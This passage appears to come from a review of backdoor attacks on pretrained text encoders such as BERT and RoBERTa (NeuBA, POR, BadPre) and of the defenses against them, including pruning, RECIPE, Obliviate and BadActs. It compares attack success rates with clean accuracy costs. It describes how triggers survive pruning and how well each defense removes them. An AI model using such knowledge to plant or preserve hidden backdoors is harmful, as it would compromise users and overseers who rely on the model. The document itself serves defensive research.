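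### Nine tasks and three backdoors

Zhao and colleagues provide a wider set of tasks. They planted NeuBA and both versions of POR in BERT, with six triggers each, and averaged results over five runs. Besides the datasets already mentioned, they used abusive tweets (Twitter), a second spam collection (Lingspam), and reviews with five grades (SST-5 and Yelp). Each cell for a backdoored encoder shows the ASR before and after pruning:

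| Task | Clean BERT | NeuBA | POR-1 | POR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.0% | 75.9 → 14.6% | 100.0 → 48.0% | 99.6 → 59.9% |
| IMDB | 9.3% | 11.2 → 9.1% | 99.5 → 54.1% | 99.7 → 24.6% |
| OLID | 30.9% | 87.9 → 55.5% | 100.0 → 98.4% | 100.0 → 98.7% |
| Twitter | 7.4% | 26.9 → 8.2% | 98.3 → 27.1% | 99.7 → 24.6% |
| Enron | 0.4% | 31.5 → 3.7% | 58.6 → 49.9% | 35.4 → 15.5% |
| Lingspam | 4.1% | 40.9 → 7.9% | 98.5 → 3.4% | 98.1 → 5.8% |
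| SST-5 | 25.3% | 74.5 → 35.0% | 100.0 → 78.6% | 100.0 → 73.8% |
| AG News | 5.6% | 34.8 → 13.6% | 78.0 → 64.1% | 91.4 → 72.6% |
| Yelp | 12.1% | 23.8 → 11.6% | 80.1 → 62.1% | 95.4 → 35.0% |
| Average | 11.5% | 45.2 → 17.7% | 90.3 → 54.0% | 91.0 → 45.6% |

The clean BERT column shows how much of the ASR comes from ordinary errors rather than the backdoor. NeuBA's average ASR was 33.8 points above the clean model's before pruning and 6.2 points above it afterwards, so pruning removed about 82% of the excess. It removed 46% for POR-1 and 57% for POR-2.

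The averages obscure the same kind of variation as in the platform test. Pruning removed both POR backdoors on Lingspam, a spam dataset, but did practically nothing against them on OLID, a dataset of offensive tweets, where the triggers still worked more than 98% of the time.

The pruning method behind these figures is unclear. The paper's appendix describes it in one sentence, as selective pruning by activation value followed by fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues do not give the share of neurons pruned, the layers or the data used for the ranking, or say whether they pruned before or after the first fine-tuning. They define ASR as the share of triggered texts that receive the target label, but do not specify how they combine the six triggers. Some entries for two other defenses in the same table repeat exactly from one attack to another, which suggests a copying error. The pruning entries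 do not repeat, and they are still useful for comparing attacks.

### Pruning small weights in a retrieval encoder

Xu and colleagues planted a backdoor in E5 that changes search results instead of class labels. Their attacker trains the encoder on 27,500 clean question-passage pairs and 2,752 poisoned ones, so that it ranks irrelevant passages first when a question contains the word "author". A language model searches Wikipedia with this encoder, up to five times per question in the defense tests, and writes an answer from what it finds. Because the attacker trains the backdoor for retrieval, the attack is not task-agnostic in the way that POR and NeuBA are.

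Their pruning rule does not consider activations at all. It looks at the individual weights in the encoder's linear layers and sets the 30% with the smallest absolute values to zero. A fixed mask keeps those weights at zero while the defender fine-tunes the rest on 27,500 clean pairs, for between 5 and 30 passes. The damage is the gap between the F1 scores (the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones) on clean and triggered questions:

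| Defense | HotpotQA clean | HotpotQA triggered | Gap | TriviaQA clean | TriviaQA triggered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.99 | 25.62 | 28.37 | 72.35 | 46.71 | 25.64 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 55.51 | 25.46 | 30.05 | 70.62 | 47.50 | 23.12 |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 | 28.64 | 71.74 | 47.64 | 24.10 |

Neither defense had much effect, even though Xu and colleagues report the training length that gave the best triggered score. A defender who does not know the trigger could not choose the length this way, so the reported results favor the defenses.

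Removing small weights is much gentler than removing neurons. If a layer's weights follow a normal distribution around zero, the smallest 30% account for only about 1.5% of the sum of the squared weights. Pruning them removes some weights from many neurons but need not delete any neuron entirely, and a neuron with large weights for the trigger keeps nearly all of its response. Deleting a feed-forward neuron removes its whole contribution, however large its weights.

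Fine-tuning alone may have failed because of the training data. The attacker also used 27,500 clean pairs, and if these overlap with the defender's, the backdoored encoder already fits most of the defender's data. Zhu, Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning image classifiers in that situation produces only tiny gradients. The E5 result is good evidence against relying on magnitude pruning with clean fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how this encoder would respond to deleting dormant neurons.

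### Why the results disagree

The two NeuBA studies differ most obviously in the order of the steps. Zhang and colleagues pruned a finished classifier, and the higher of their two rates on SST-2 was 12.5%. Zhu and colleagues pruned the encoder first and were left with 65.9%. Pruning later gives the defender a ranking that reflects the actual task, and the classifier is trained on clean data both before and after the deletions. Fine-tuning may also undo a defense applied before it. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor for image encoders that becomes active only when the user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. They report that six defenses, including fine-pruning, either could not reliably remove the backdoor without a substantial loss of usefulness or failed after such fine-tuning.

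The order of pruning and fine-tuning cannot explain everything, because the pattern partly reverses on VGGNet, a convolutional image network that the two NeuBA studies also tested. When Zhang and colleagues pruned after fine-tuning, the higher class rates were 82.1% for waste sorting, 24.2% for cats and dogs, and 42.0% for traffic signs. When Zhu and colleagues pruned most heavily before fine-tuning, the maximum rates were 21.0%, 37.8% and 3.5%. Pruning first did better on waste sorting and traffic signs. The two groups probably removed different shares of the network, which might matter more than the order.

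They also ranked the neurons on different data. Ranking on task data puts the many neurons the task doesn't need at the bottom, but this doesn't necessarily help the user find the backdoor neurons, which may be anywhere among them. Zhu and colleagues ranked neurons on text from the same book corpus that NeuBA's creators had used to plant the backdoor, so an unfamiliar style of text is unlikely to explain their weaker results. None of these studies changes only the ranking data, so they don't isolate its effect.

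The choice of attack alone does not explain the remaining differences. POR resisted pruning better than NeuBA in the nine-task comparison, but worse in the platform test. With a third of the neurons pruned in the platform test, the best NeuBA trigger still worked 88.3% of the time on HSOL and 70.7% on AG News, while POR's success rate fell to about 7% on both. Results for POR on AG News also differ between tests. AG News was one of the easy datasets for pruning the POR encoder in the platform test, but in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, POR still succeeded 64.1% and 72.6% of the time on it.

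These contradictions probably arise because the studies used different encoders. Zhu and colleagues tested published ones, in which NeuBA's best trigger succeeded almost every time. Zhao and colleagues backdoored their own, and their NeuBA backdoor was weak even before pruning, with an average ASR of 45.2%. A weaker backdoor should be easier to remove. Backdoors planted with the same attack share a training objective, but their strength and location can also depend on the triggers, the amount of training and the starting weights.

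Results also vary by chance between fine-tuning runs. Before any defense, the NeuBA rate for the negative class on SST-2 averaged 93.0% over five runs by Zhang and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points. It varies because a trigger's label and strength depend partly on how the classifier is initialized. Zhu and colleagues mention repeated runs only for an experiment with very little data. If their main figures come from single runs, differences of 10 or 20 points between them may be due to chance. Differences as large as 98% against 7% are much harder to explain that way.

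Some of the disagreement also comes from how the studies summarize results across several triggers. After pruning a third of the NeuBA encoder's neurons, Zhu and colleagues measured an average ASR of 36.5% on HSOL and a maximum of 88.3%. There were six triggers, so the other five must have averaged about 26%. An attacker who uses the most effective trigger symbol still succeeds almost nine times in ten, although the average suggests that pruning removed most of the attack. On RoBERTa, pruning two thirds of the neurons gave an average ASR of 38.0% and a maximum of 98.2% on AG News.

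The BadPre figures show less of this spread. After the last block was cleared, the average and maximum on SST-2 were 21.6% and 22.0%, so all five triggers were about equally weak. BadPre trains the encoder to treat every trigger the same, whereas POR and NeuBA assign each trigger its own target vector, and pruning can remove one of these associations while leaving another. The average is therefore a particularly poor guide to safety for those two attacks. If Zhao and colleagues averaged over triggers, the best trigger in each of their pruned encoders may succeed considerably more often than the figures in the table.

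Zhang and colleagues also chose the pruning size for each dataset by measuring attack success, which no real defender could do. Their low attack success rates therefore show that a suitable size existed for most classes, but not that a defender could have found it. Some rates would probably have been higher if they had fixed one share in advance for all three datasets.

Without that knowledge, a platform might choose to prune a third of the neurons, which was enough to stop POR on HSOL and AG News in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. If it then received the NeuBA version of BERT, pruning that many neurons would leave NeuBA's best trigger working 100% of the time on SST-2, 88.3% on HSOL and 70.7% on AG News.

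## What pruning costs in clean accuracy, and when to stop

Deleting more neurons might remove the backdoors that survived these tests, but it also removes neurons that the classifier uses on ordinary text. The resulting drop in accuracy depends heavily on whether the defender retrains the network afterwards.

### Deleting neurons without retraining

In 2021 Shen and colleagues tracked the attack's effectiveness and the model's accuracy as they deleted feed-forward neurons from a POR-backdoored BERT, starting with those least active on clean text. They rated each trigger by its effectiveness value E, the smallest number of copies that flips the label.

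| Neurons deleted | Clean accuracy | Triggers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.35% | all work |
| 30% | 89.45% | E unchanged for most |
| 50% | 65% | two still effective |

With 30% of the neurons pruned, the classifier made more than six times as many mistakes as before, and most triggers still worked as well as before. The results at 50% pruning are harder to interpret. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate on a task with two equal classes, and a classifier this damaged may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. A higher E doesn't mean the attack failed, because an attacker can often insert the trigger again.

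*SynGhost* (2024), which uses sentence structures as triggers, reports a similar pattern. The attack stayed effective until pruning had removed 35% of the neurons on IMDB and 45% on OffensEval, a dataset of offensive tweets. By the time half the neurons were gone, accuracy had fallen too low for any user to accept.

Neither test seems to have included retraining after the deletions. Shen and colleagues conclude that fine-pruning is ineffective against POR, but their result supports only the narrower claim that deletion alone ruins the classifier before it stops most of the triggers.

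### What retraining recovers

Zhu and colleagues also deleted half of the feed-forward neurons in a POR-backdoored BERT, but then fine-tuned it on SST-2, where it reached 90.17% accuracy, compared with 91.87% for the same encoder without pruning. The tasks differ, so the gap between 65% and 90% doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. Pleiter and colleagues measured that effect within one experiment on tabular data, where pruning lowered accuracy by 25.2 percentage points and fine-tuning restored 21.9 of them.

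Losses in clean accuracy were also small in other tests that included retraining. When Zhang and colleagues pruned and retrained a NeuBA-backdoored classifier, its accuracy on SST-2 fell by 1.2 points. Across nine tasks, Zhao and colleagues measured average losses of 0.52 points for NeuBA, 0.22 for POR-1 and 0.30 for POR-2. Accuracy rose slightly in 10 of their 27 combinations of task and attack.

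The largest loss was 1.46 points, for NeuBA on the five-grade Yelp reviews, where accuracy fell from 64.46% to 63.00%. A clean BERT scored 62.98% on the same task, so the pruned encoder was about as accurate as an ordinary one, and the user may not have lost anything.

Small losses also don't show that the defense worked. On OLID, pruning lowered clean accuracy by 1.28 points for POR-1 and 0.70 for POR-2 but left both attacks almost intact. The losses may be small because the pruning was light, but Zhao and colleagues don't give the share of neurons deleted.

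### The price of heavy pruning

Zhu and colleagues do report their pruning sizes. Each cell below gives clean accuracy with no defense, with a third of the feed-forward neurons deleted, and with half deleted (two thirds for the NeuBA encoders). All accuracies were measured after fine-tuning.

| Encoder | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR, BERT | 91.87 → 90.44 → 90.17% | 95.63 → 95.59 → 95.51% | 91.16 → 90.57 → 90.46% |
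| BadPre, BERT | 91.54 → 89.40 → 89.02% | 95.51 → 94.99 → 95.39% | 91.20 → 90.50 → 90.42% |
| NeuBA, BERT | 92.20 → 90.77 → 88.91% | 95.51 → 95.55 → 95.43% | 91.59 → 90.99 → 90.12% |
| NeuBA, RoBERTa | 94.73 → 92.42 → 89.73% | 95.07 → 95.11 → 95.43% | 91.30 → 90.71 → 89.91% |

RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 5 points on SST-2, nearly doubling its error rate, but rose slightly on hate speech (HSOL). One plausible reason is that single words are often enough to identify hate speech, whereas judging a film review can depend on how the words combine. A damaged encoder would then still be good enough to detect hate speech but not to judge reviews. Clearing only the last feed-forward block lowered accuracy by at most half a point on any of the three datasets.

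Image encoders lost more accuracy. After the heaviest pruning, a vision transformer fell from 95.58% to 89.51% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.76% to 89.48% on cats and dogs. VGGNet fell from 95.92% to 88.16% on cats and dogs. The transformer lost only half a percentage point on traffic signs, but Zhu and colleagues had reduced that task to two kinds of sign, which makes it easy.

A platform that tested its pruned encoders only on HSOL or traffic signs would therefore conclude that heavy pruning is almost free.

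### Separating the cost of pruning from the cost of removal

Deleting a third of any network's neurons is likely to reduce its accuracy somewhat, so a drop after pruning may have nothing to do with the backdoor. To measure this effect, Zhu and colleagues pruned BERT and RoBERTa encoders that never had a backdoor. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, after they deleted a third of the neurons and fine-tuned. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

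| Encoder | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, clean | 0.77 | 0.28 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| BERT, POR | 1.43 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| BERT, BadPre | 2.14 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| BERT, NeuBA | 1.43 | −0.04 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa, clean | 1.76 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa, NeuBA | 2.31 | −0.04 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

On average, clean BERT lost about as much accuracy as the POR and NeuBA versions, and on AG News it lost more than any backdoored BERT. Both RoBERTa encoders started at 94.73% on SST-2, so their losses of 1.76 and 2.31 points are comparable. The 0.55-point difference is about ten of the roughly 1,820 test sentences and could easily be chance. Most of the accuracy loss therefore seems to come from pruning itself.

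There is no such control for the heaviest pruning of the text encoders, so it is unclear whether the backdoor worsened RoBERTa's 5-point loss or whether any RoBERTa pruned as heavily would lose as much.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, argue that every evaluation of a backdoor defense should include this kind of control. They train a "twin" of each backdoored model with the same recipe and random seed but practically no poisoned data (at most ten images), and apply the same defense to both. If Q is clean accuracy and D is the defense, the two costs are

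reported cost = Q(backdoored) − Q(D applied to backdoored)

tare = Q(twin) − Q(D applied to twin)

The name comes from weighing, where the tare is the weight of the empty container. Xu, Xu and Zhu credit the control to *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, a 2025 review of defense evaluation by Abad and colleagues that included models with no attack and recommended the comparison.

Their fine-pruning results show how misleading a reported accuracy loss can be. They tested image classifiers with a *BadNets* trigger, using eleven random seeds. The clean twins started at 93.71% accuracy and lost 1.05 points. The backdoored networks started about 2 points lower, and the figures imply that fine-pruning raised their accuracy by about 0.2 points. A paper that reported only the backdoored networks would miss the loss of about a point in clean ones.

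In another experiment, the learning-rate schedule determined whether fine-pruning raised or lowered clean accuracy. For one attack, WaNet, *BackdoorBench* trains its networks with a schedule that never lowers the learning rate, which leaves them under-trained. Fine-pruning appeared to improve the twins' accuracy by 1.68 points because its last step gave them training they had missed. When Xu, Xu and Zhu corrected the schedule, the twins started with higher accuracy and fine-pruning lowered it by 0.86 points.

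The loss in clean accuracy also depends on how much clean data the defender has. On a network with no backdoor, fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Two papers can therefore report very different losses for the same defense because the defender had more data in one of them.

All of these experiments used image classifiers, so the effect sizes may not carry over to BERT. The same underlying problem applies to BERT, though, because pruning a fine-tuned text classifier also involves a second round of training. That extra training could account for some of the small gains that Zhao and colleagues report, but there is no way to tell without a pruned clean BERT for comparison.

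The control matters most to a platform, which has to treat encoders without knowing which ones contain a backdoor. If a share p of them do, the expected cost of the defense is

(1 − p) × tare + p × reported cost

If 1% of the RoBERTa encoders on a platform contained a backdoor and the accuracy losses on SST-2 were typical, pruning a third of the neurons in every encoder would lower clean accuracy by an average of 0.99 × 1.76 + 0.01 × 2.31 = 1.77 points. Nearly all of that loss would fall on users whose encoders had no backdoor.

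### Choosing when to stop

A defender can measure clean accuracy but not attack success, so the usual rule is to stop pruning once accuracy has dropped by a preset amount. The original fine-pruning experiments set this limit at 4%, and recent work uses similar limits. Shen, Cai and colleagues use 4 points, and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* uses 2.5%.

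This rule removes the backdoor only if attack success falls before accuracy does. It mostly did in the 2018 image and speech networks. With POR, accuracy fell first, and was already down 8.9 points when 30% of the neurons had been pruned and most triggers still worked. A defender who allowed a drop of 4 points would have stopped before then, with the backdoor still working.

Part of the problem is that these rules measure accuracy before retraining, when the loss is much larger than it will be afterward. A 4-point limit applied at that stage would have made Pleiter and colleagues stop pruning long before the backdoor was gone, although their final accuracy loss was only 3.3 points.

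A defender could instead fine-tune at each pruning size and apply the limit to the result. This takes one training run per size, which is affordable for a BERT classifier. It would allow much heavier pruning, but it still wouldn't show whether the backdoor was gone. The heaviest pruning by Zhu and colleagues gives an idea of what to expect on SST-2:

| Encoder | Accuracy lost after fine-tuning | Within 2.5 points? | Within 4 points? | Maximum ASR left |
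|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR, BERT | 1.70 points | yes | yes | 63.6% |
| BadPre, BERT | 2.52 points | no | yes | 19.6% |
| NeuBA, BERT | 3.29 points | no | yes | 65.9% |
| NeuBA, RoBERTa | 5.00 points | no | no | 73.5% |

A defender who accepts a loss of at most 2.5 points in clean accuracy would keep the POR encoder, whose best trigger still works almost two thirds of the time, and narrowly reject the BadPre encoder, where pruning worked best. The loss of clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether pruning has removed the backdoor.

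The limit restricts only the average loss of accuracy on the texts the defender used for checking. A loss of 4 points matters little on SST-5, where a clean BERT is right about half the time. On the Enron spam data, where a clean BERT has a 0.9% error rate, the same loss would mean more than five times as many mistakes. The loss can also be concentrated in one class. If a tenth of the texts are hate speech, a classifier could miss an additional 40% of them and still lose only 4 points overall.

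Published results often avoid the problem of when to stop pruning by using information that a defender lacks. Xu, Xu and Zhu measured how much this matters for ANP, a defense that learns which neurons to mask. *BackdoorBench* chooses ANP's masking threshold using attack success on the test set. With that threshold, ANP lowered the clean accuracy of the *BadNets* twins by 2.49 points, compared with 6.44 points under a rule that never uses attack success. For WaNet, the loss rose from 1.78 to 6.79 points. Xu, Xu and Zhu had predicted that the two rules would agree to within a point. Published figures for the accuracy BERT loses to pruning may be too low for the same reason, at least where researchers used attack success to choose how much to prune.

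Defenders could avoid the problem by finding the triggers first and pruning until they stop working. Zhao and colleagues search for words that change the encoder's output the way a backdoor does. They accept a candidate if adding it to a text changes the output greatly (cosine similarity to the original output below 0.4) and adding it to different texts makes their outputs nearly identical (similarity above 0.9). The test needs no labels, so a platform could repeat it after each round of pruning. In their most thorough search, they recovered 99% to 100% of single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers, which BERT may split into several tokens. A trigger that the search missed could still work after pruning.

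### Abilities that nobody has checked

Nearly all accuracy figures for text encoders come from tasks that assign one label to a whole text. *SynGhost* also attacks classifiers for paraphrase recognition and logical inference between sentences, but its pruning test covers only film reviews and offensive tweets.

*Backdoor in the Loop* comes closest to a broader test. Its search encoder remained useful for answering questions after pruning and retraining, but the experiment pruned individual weights rather than whole neurons.

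Named entity recognition, which marks names of people and places in a text, would be a more demanding test because its classifier reads the vector of every token, not just CLS. Pruning neurons ranked by their activation at CLS, as Zhu and colleagues do, could therefore hurt performance on this task much more than on sentiment classification. Shen and colleagues showed that POR works against entity recognition, but they report no entity recognition scores for pruned encoders.

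## Repairing or restraining neurons instead of deleting them

Pruning removes a neuron entirely, so the neuron stops responding to the trigger but also stops contributing on ordinary text. Any backdoor neuron that the ranking misses keeps its full strength. Other defenses make partial adjustments across the network, such as shrinking the weights that feed its neurons, training added modules to outweigh them, or limiting activations while the classifier runs.

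### Shrinking weights during further pretraining

Zhu and colleagues ran their pruning tests as a comparison for their own method, RECIPE (from "regularized continual pre-training"). The platform continues to pretrain a suspicious encoder on clean text, with a penalty on the size of its weights:

L = Σ_i ‖W_i‖ + L_PT

L_PT is the ordinary pretraining loss, which for BERT is masked-word prediction. The sum runs over the layers the defender chooses to penalize, and ‖W_i‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer i. For BERT, Zhu and colleagues penalize the matrix W1 in each of the 12 feed-forward blocks and freeze everything else, so training changes about 28 million weights, a quarter of the encoder. For RoBERTa, they also penalize the attention layers' query weights and let all parameters change.

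The penalty should hurt the backdoor most, even though it treats all neurons alike. In plain gradient descent with step size η, it multiplies every row of W1 by 1 − η/‖W1‖ at each step. The pretraining loss on clean text counteracts this shrinkage for neurons that help to predict masked words. A neuron that is inactive on clean text gets almost no gradient from that loss, so its row keeps shrinking. The same lack of gradient protects a backdoor during ordinary fine-tuning.

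Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1, and w·x is 0 on clean text and 4 with the trigger. Its activation with the trigger is GELU(3), or about 3.0. Halving the weight row w while keeping the bias fixed reduces this activation to 0.84, and shrinking w to a quarter of its original size reduces it to zero.

Zhu and colleagues tested each term separately on the BadPre encoder and also varied the weight of the penalty. These are the results on SST-2 after fine-tuning:

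| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Maximum ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54% | 99.34% |
| Pretraining loss alone | 91.76% | 95.49% |
| Penalty alone | 82.59% | 19.85% |
| Both, penalty × 0.1 | 91.65% | 96.81% |
| Both, penalty × 0.5 | 91.32% | 18.26% |
| Both, penalty × 1 (RECIPE) | 90.12% | 12.72% |
| Both, penalty × 1.5 | 84.90% | 17.65% |

More pretraining on clean text barely affects the backdoor. The penalty removes most of it but damages the encoder, and the pretraining loss limits that damage. The higher ASR at a penalty of 1.5 (17.65%) probably comes from ordinary errors rather than a return of the backdoor. The model misclassifies 15% of clean sentences, and errors at that rate would alone account for most of the ASR.

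With both terms, RECIPE gave the following results. Each cell shows clean accuracy and then maximum ASR:

| Encoder | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR, BERT | 90.61 / 15.18% | 95.35 / 6.17% | 90.54 / 10.91% |
| BadPre, BERT | 90.12 / 12.72% | 94.99 / 5.29% | 90.03 / 5.32% |
| NeuBA, BERT | 90.12 / 12.28% | 95.51 / 5.45% | 90.20 / 6.56% |
| NeuBA, RoBERTa | 92.97 / 12.39% | 95.55 / 5.53% | 89.92 / 18.60% |

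On SST-2, the heaviest pruning had left attack success rates between 19.6% and 73.5%, and RECIPE brought them close to each encoder's ordinary error rate. On the other two datasets, heavy pruning had already worked about as well as RECIPE for the BERT encoders. RECIPE's weakest result was on a NeuBA-backdoored vision transformer, where the best trigger still succeeded 68.0% of the time on waste sorting.

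The method needs little text. The main experiments used 20,000 samples from the book corpus. With 1,000 samples, the maximum ASR on SST-2 was 23.3% for POR, 16.5% for BadPre and 13.1% for NeuBA. Web text worked about as well as books. For BadPre, five samples lowered the maximum ASR to 22.6%, though clean accuracy fell to 86.2%. This fits the ablation, in which the penalty was mainly responsible for removing the backdoors and the text mainly preserved accuracy.

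A platform would find it harder to choose how long to train. Zhu and colleagues trained for 4 passes over the text for POR, 8 for BadPre and 10 for NeuBA, which assumes that the defender knows the attack. The length matters because the BadPre trigger's success dropped sharply only at the end of the third pass. The test of side effects on a clean BERT used the 4-pass version, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.27 points, compared with 0.72 for pruning a third of the neurons. The 10-pass version might lower it more.

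### Neurons that still respond after the repair

Zhu and colleagues also repeated their count of trigger-only neurons after the repair:

| Encoder | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR, BERT | 1,455 → 749 | 1,209 → 585 | 1,522 → 241 |
| NeuBA, BERT | 2,065 → 1,535 | 1,555 → 486 | 1,633 → 670 |

On SST-2, the number of neurons responding to NeuBA triggers fell by only a quarter, but the attack almost stopped working. The most effective trigger succeeded 12.3% of the time, close to the classifier's 9.9% error rate on clean sentences. More than 1,500 neurons can therefore respond to a trigger without making the attack work.

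Some of these neurons may have reacted only to the odd symbol in the sentence. Others may have carried the backdoor and now respond too weakly to matter. In the example with a bias of −1, shrinking the row to 30% of its size lowers the triggered activation from 3.0 to 0.12, a 96% drop, but the neuron still counts as active. The totals also don't show whether the 1,535 neurons were all among the original 2,065.

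A defender therefore can't judge a repair by the number of neurons that still respond. That number fell most, by 84%, in the POR encoder on AG News, but the encoder's best trigger still succeeded 10.9% of the time. On HSOL, about half of the neurons still responded, but the success rate was lower, at 6.2%.

### Later tests of RECIPE

Zhao and colleagues included RECIPE in their comparison on nine tasks. Against POR-2, it lowered the average ASR from 91.0% to 21.1%, removing about 88% of the excess ASR over a clean BERT, compared with 57% for pruning. RECIPE reduced accuracy by an average of 0.72 points, compared with 0.30 for pruning, and half of RECIPE's total loss came from the five-grade Yelp reviews.

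On seven of the tasks, RECIPE left the ASR within about 10 points of a clean BERT's. The exceptions were OLID (54.5%, against 30.9% for the clean model) and SST-5 (52.1%, against 25.3%), neither of which was in the original evaluation.

RECIPE's results for NeuBA and POR-1 are identical on five of the nine tasks, which is probably a copying error. On the other four tasks, RECIPE and pruning did about equally well against NeuBA, with average rates of 22.5% and 21.9%.

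Zhao and colleagues repair encoders differently, using triggers that they have recovered by search. Their loss is

Σ MSE(M(x ⊕ t; θ), M(x; θ)) + λ Σ MSE(M(x; θ), M(x; θ₀))

where θ₀ is a frozen copy of the backdoored encoder. The first sum pulls the output for a triggered text towards the output for the same text without the trigger. The second keeps outputs for clean texts where they were. This is nearly POR's own training method in reverse, and it lowered the average ASR for POR-2 to 13.4%, close to the clean model's 11.5%. Training against the trigger itself is more direct than shrinking every weight, but it depends on a successful search.

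### Outweighing a frozen encoder

RECIPE assumes that the user will later fine-tune the whole encoder, which helps restore accuracy. Many users now use parameter-efficient fine-tuning instead, freezing the encoder and training only small added modules to save memory. This leaves every backdoored weight as the attacker set it.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Obliviate*, describe a defense for these users. They tested it with three kinds of module. Adapters are small layers inserted into each transformer layer, LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices to existing weight matrices, and prefix-tuning places trained vectors in front of the text. In RoBERTa the modules contain between 0.44% and 1.44% of the parameters. The user trains them with the loss

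L = L_task − λ_amp Σ_p ‖W_p‖ + λ_reg Σ_h ‖a_h‖

L_task is the ordinary classification loss, W_p denotes the weights of an added module, and a_h contains the attention weights from CLS to each input token in head h.

The second term rewards large weights, the opposite of RECIPE's penalty. The "benign neurons" it amplifies are in the added modules, which the attacker did not modify. The weights in such modules usually start near zero and stay small compared with the encoder's. When they grow, the encoder's backdoor neurons still fire but contribute a smaller share of the classifier's input vector.

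The third term discourages CLS from concentrating its attention on one token. In a standard attention head, the attention weights over n tokens add up to 1, so ‖a_h‖ is 1 when all the attention goes to a single token and 1/√n when it is spread evenly, which is 0.25 for a text of 16 tokens. No trigger appears in training, so the defense relies on attention also staying spread out on triggered texts.

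Kim and colleagues attacked RoBERTa with POR, NeuBA and BadPre and fine-tuned it on SST-2, AG News and HSOL with each kind of module. Over these 27 combinations, Obliviate lowered the average ASR from 87.4% to 3.8% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.78 points. On BERT, ASR fell by 72.6 points and clean accuracy by 1.67. These ASRs count only texts that a clean model classifies correctly, so they exclude most ordinary errors. RECIPE's 12% on SST-2 includes those errors, so it is not comparable with Obliviate's results.

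The value of each term depends on the attack. These are the maximum ASRs for RoBERTa with adapters on SST-2:

| Attack | Without amplification | Without attention term | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 11.6% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| NeuBA | 65.2% | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| BadPre | 3.8% | 19.6% | 1.7% |
| UOR | 40.3% | 22.5% | 8.1% |

Amplification matters most against NeuBA and UOR, which both act on the CLS vector, while the attention term matters most against BadPre. A defender who doesn't know the attack needs both, and can set their strengths without knowing the trigger. Kim and colleagues choose the largest strengths that lower accuracy on clean validation data by no more than 2%.

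A test on a frozen RoBERTa carrying the POR backdoor applied the same 2% limit to RECIPE. After RECIPE, the most effective trigger worked 51.9% of the time with adapters, 39.8% with LoRA and 11.2% with prefix-tuning. After Obliviate, the success rates were 3.0%, 9.1% and 3.1%, respectively. RECIPE does worse here because the user's training can't repair the damage RECIPE does to the frozen encoder, so the defender has to stop the treatment sooner.

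Obliviate also worked for named entity recognition, for which Kim and colleagues adapted POR and NeuBA to corrupt all the output vectors instead of only CLS. With the defense, the average ASR was 1.21%, and the F1 score on clean text fell by 1.71 points. Obliviate was less effective for question answering. With POR and LoRA, a trigger still lowered the F1 score by 24.7 points, compared with 58.8 without the defense.

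The reward for large weights has no upper limit, so training never converges. Kim and colleagues use the standard number of passes for each type of module, 20 or 30, and warn that too much training can hurt accuracy. The experiments also cover only encoders, a limitation listed in the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), so it remains unclear how well the method works for text generators. Results vary somewhat by module type. On RoBERTa, the average ASR for POR and NeuBA was 3.4% with adapters and 5.5% with LoRA.

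### Clipping activations at run time

Yi and colleagues leave the weights alone and correct activations as each text passes through the classifier. Their defense, BadActs, first computes the share of the layers' outputs that lie within their normal bands. A low score marks a text as suspicious, and Yi and colleagues set the threshold so that 20% of clean validation texts fall below it. For suspicious texts, BadActs forces each output h into a range learned from clean data:

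h′ = max(min(h, upper), lower)

The ranges start out wide, and the defender narrows them by gradient descent, minimizing their total width plus the change they cause in the class scores of clean texts. For BERT-base, this means fitting 2 × 9,216 = 18,432 bounds.

Clipping can return a neuron's output to its clean range when deletion can't. Suppose the output lies between 0.5 and 1.5 on clean text. If the trigger raises it to 4, clipping lowers it to 1.5, and if the trigger lowers it to −1, clipping raises it to 0.5. Deletion sets it to zero in both cases, which is outside the clean range.

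Across four datasets and four kinds of trigger, BadActs lowered the average ASR to 23.9%. Clean accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 94.3% for models without a backdoor. BadActs worked best against inserted rare words, where the ASR was between 6.2% and 18.9%. On SST-2, a trigger based on writing style still worked 57.7% of the time. Clipping every text instead of only the suspicious ones lowered the average ASR to 22.3% but reduced accuracy by another 2.4 points.

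Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, retested BadActs on BERT and SST-2 with much worse accuracy:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, 2024 | Clean accuracy, retest | ASR, 2024 | ASR, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 89.8% | 82.4% | 18.9% | 37.8% |
| Fixed sentence | 89.5% | 71.4% | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Writing style | 89.2% | 76.9% | 57.7% | 45.6% |
| Sentence structure | 88.4% | 78.6% | about 50% | 42.1% |

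The attack succeeded more often than in the original test with two of the triggers and less often with the other two. Accuracy may be lower partly because too many clean texts were clipped. In the retest, the detection score worked well on inserted triggers. With a threshold that flagged about 5% of clean texts, it missed 0.3% of texts with rare words and none with the fixed sentence, but it missed 60% of texts with the style trigger and 92% of those with the structural one.

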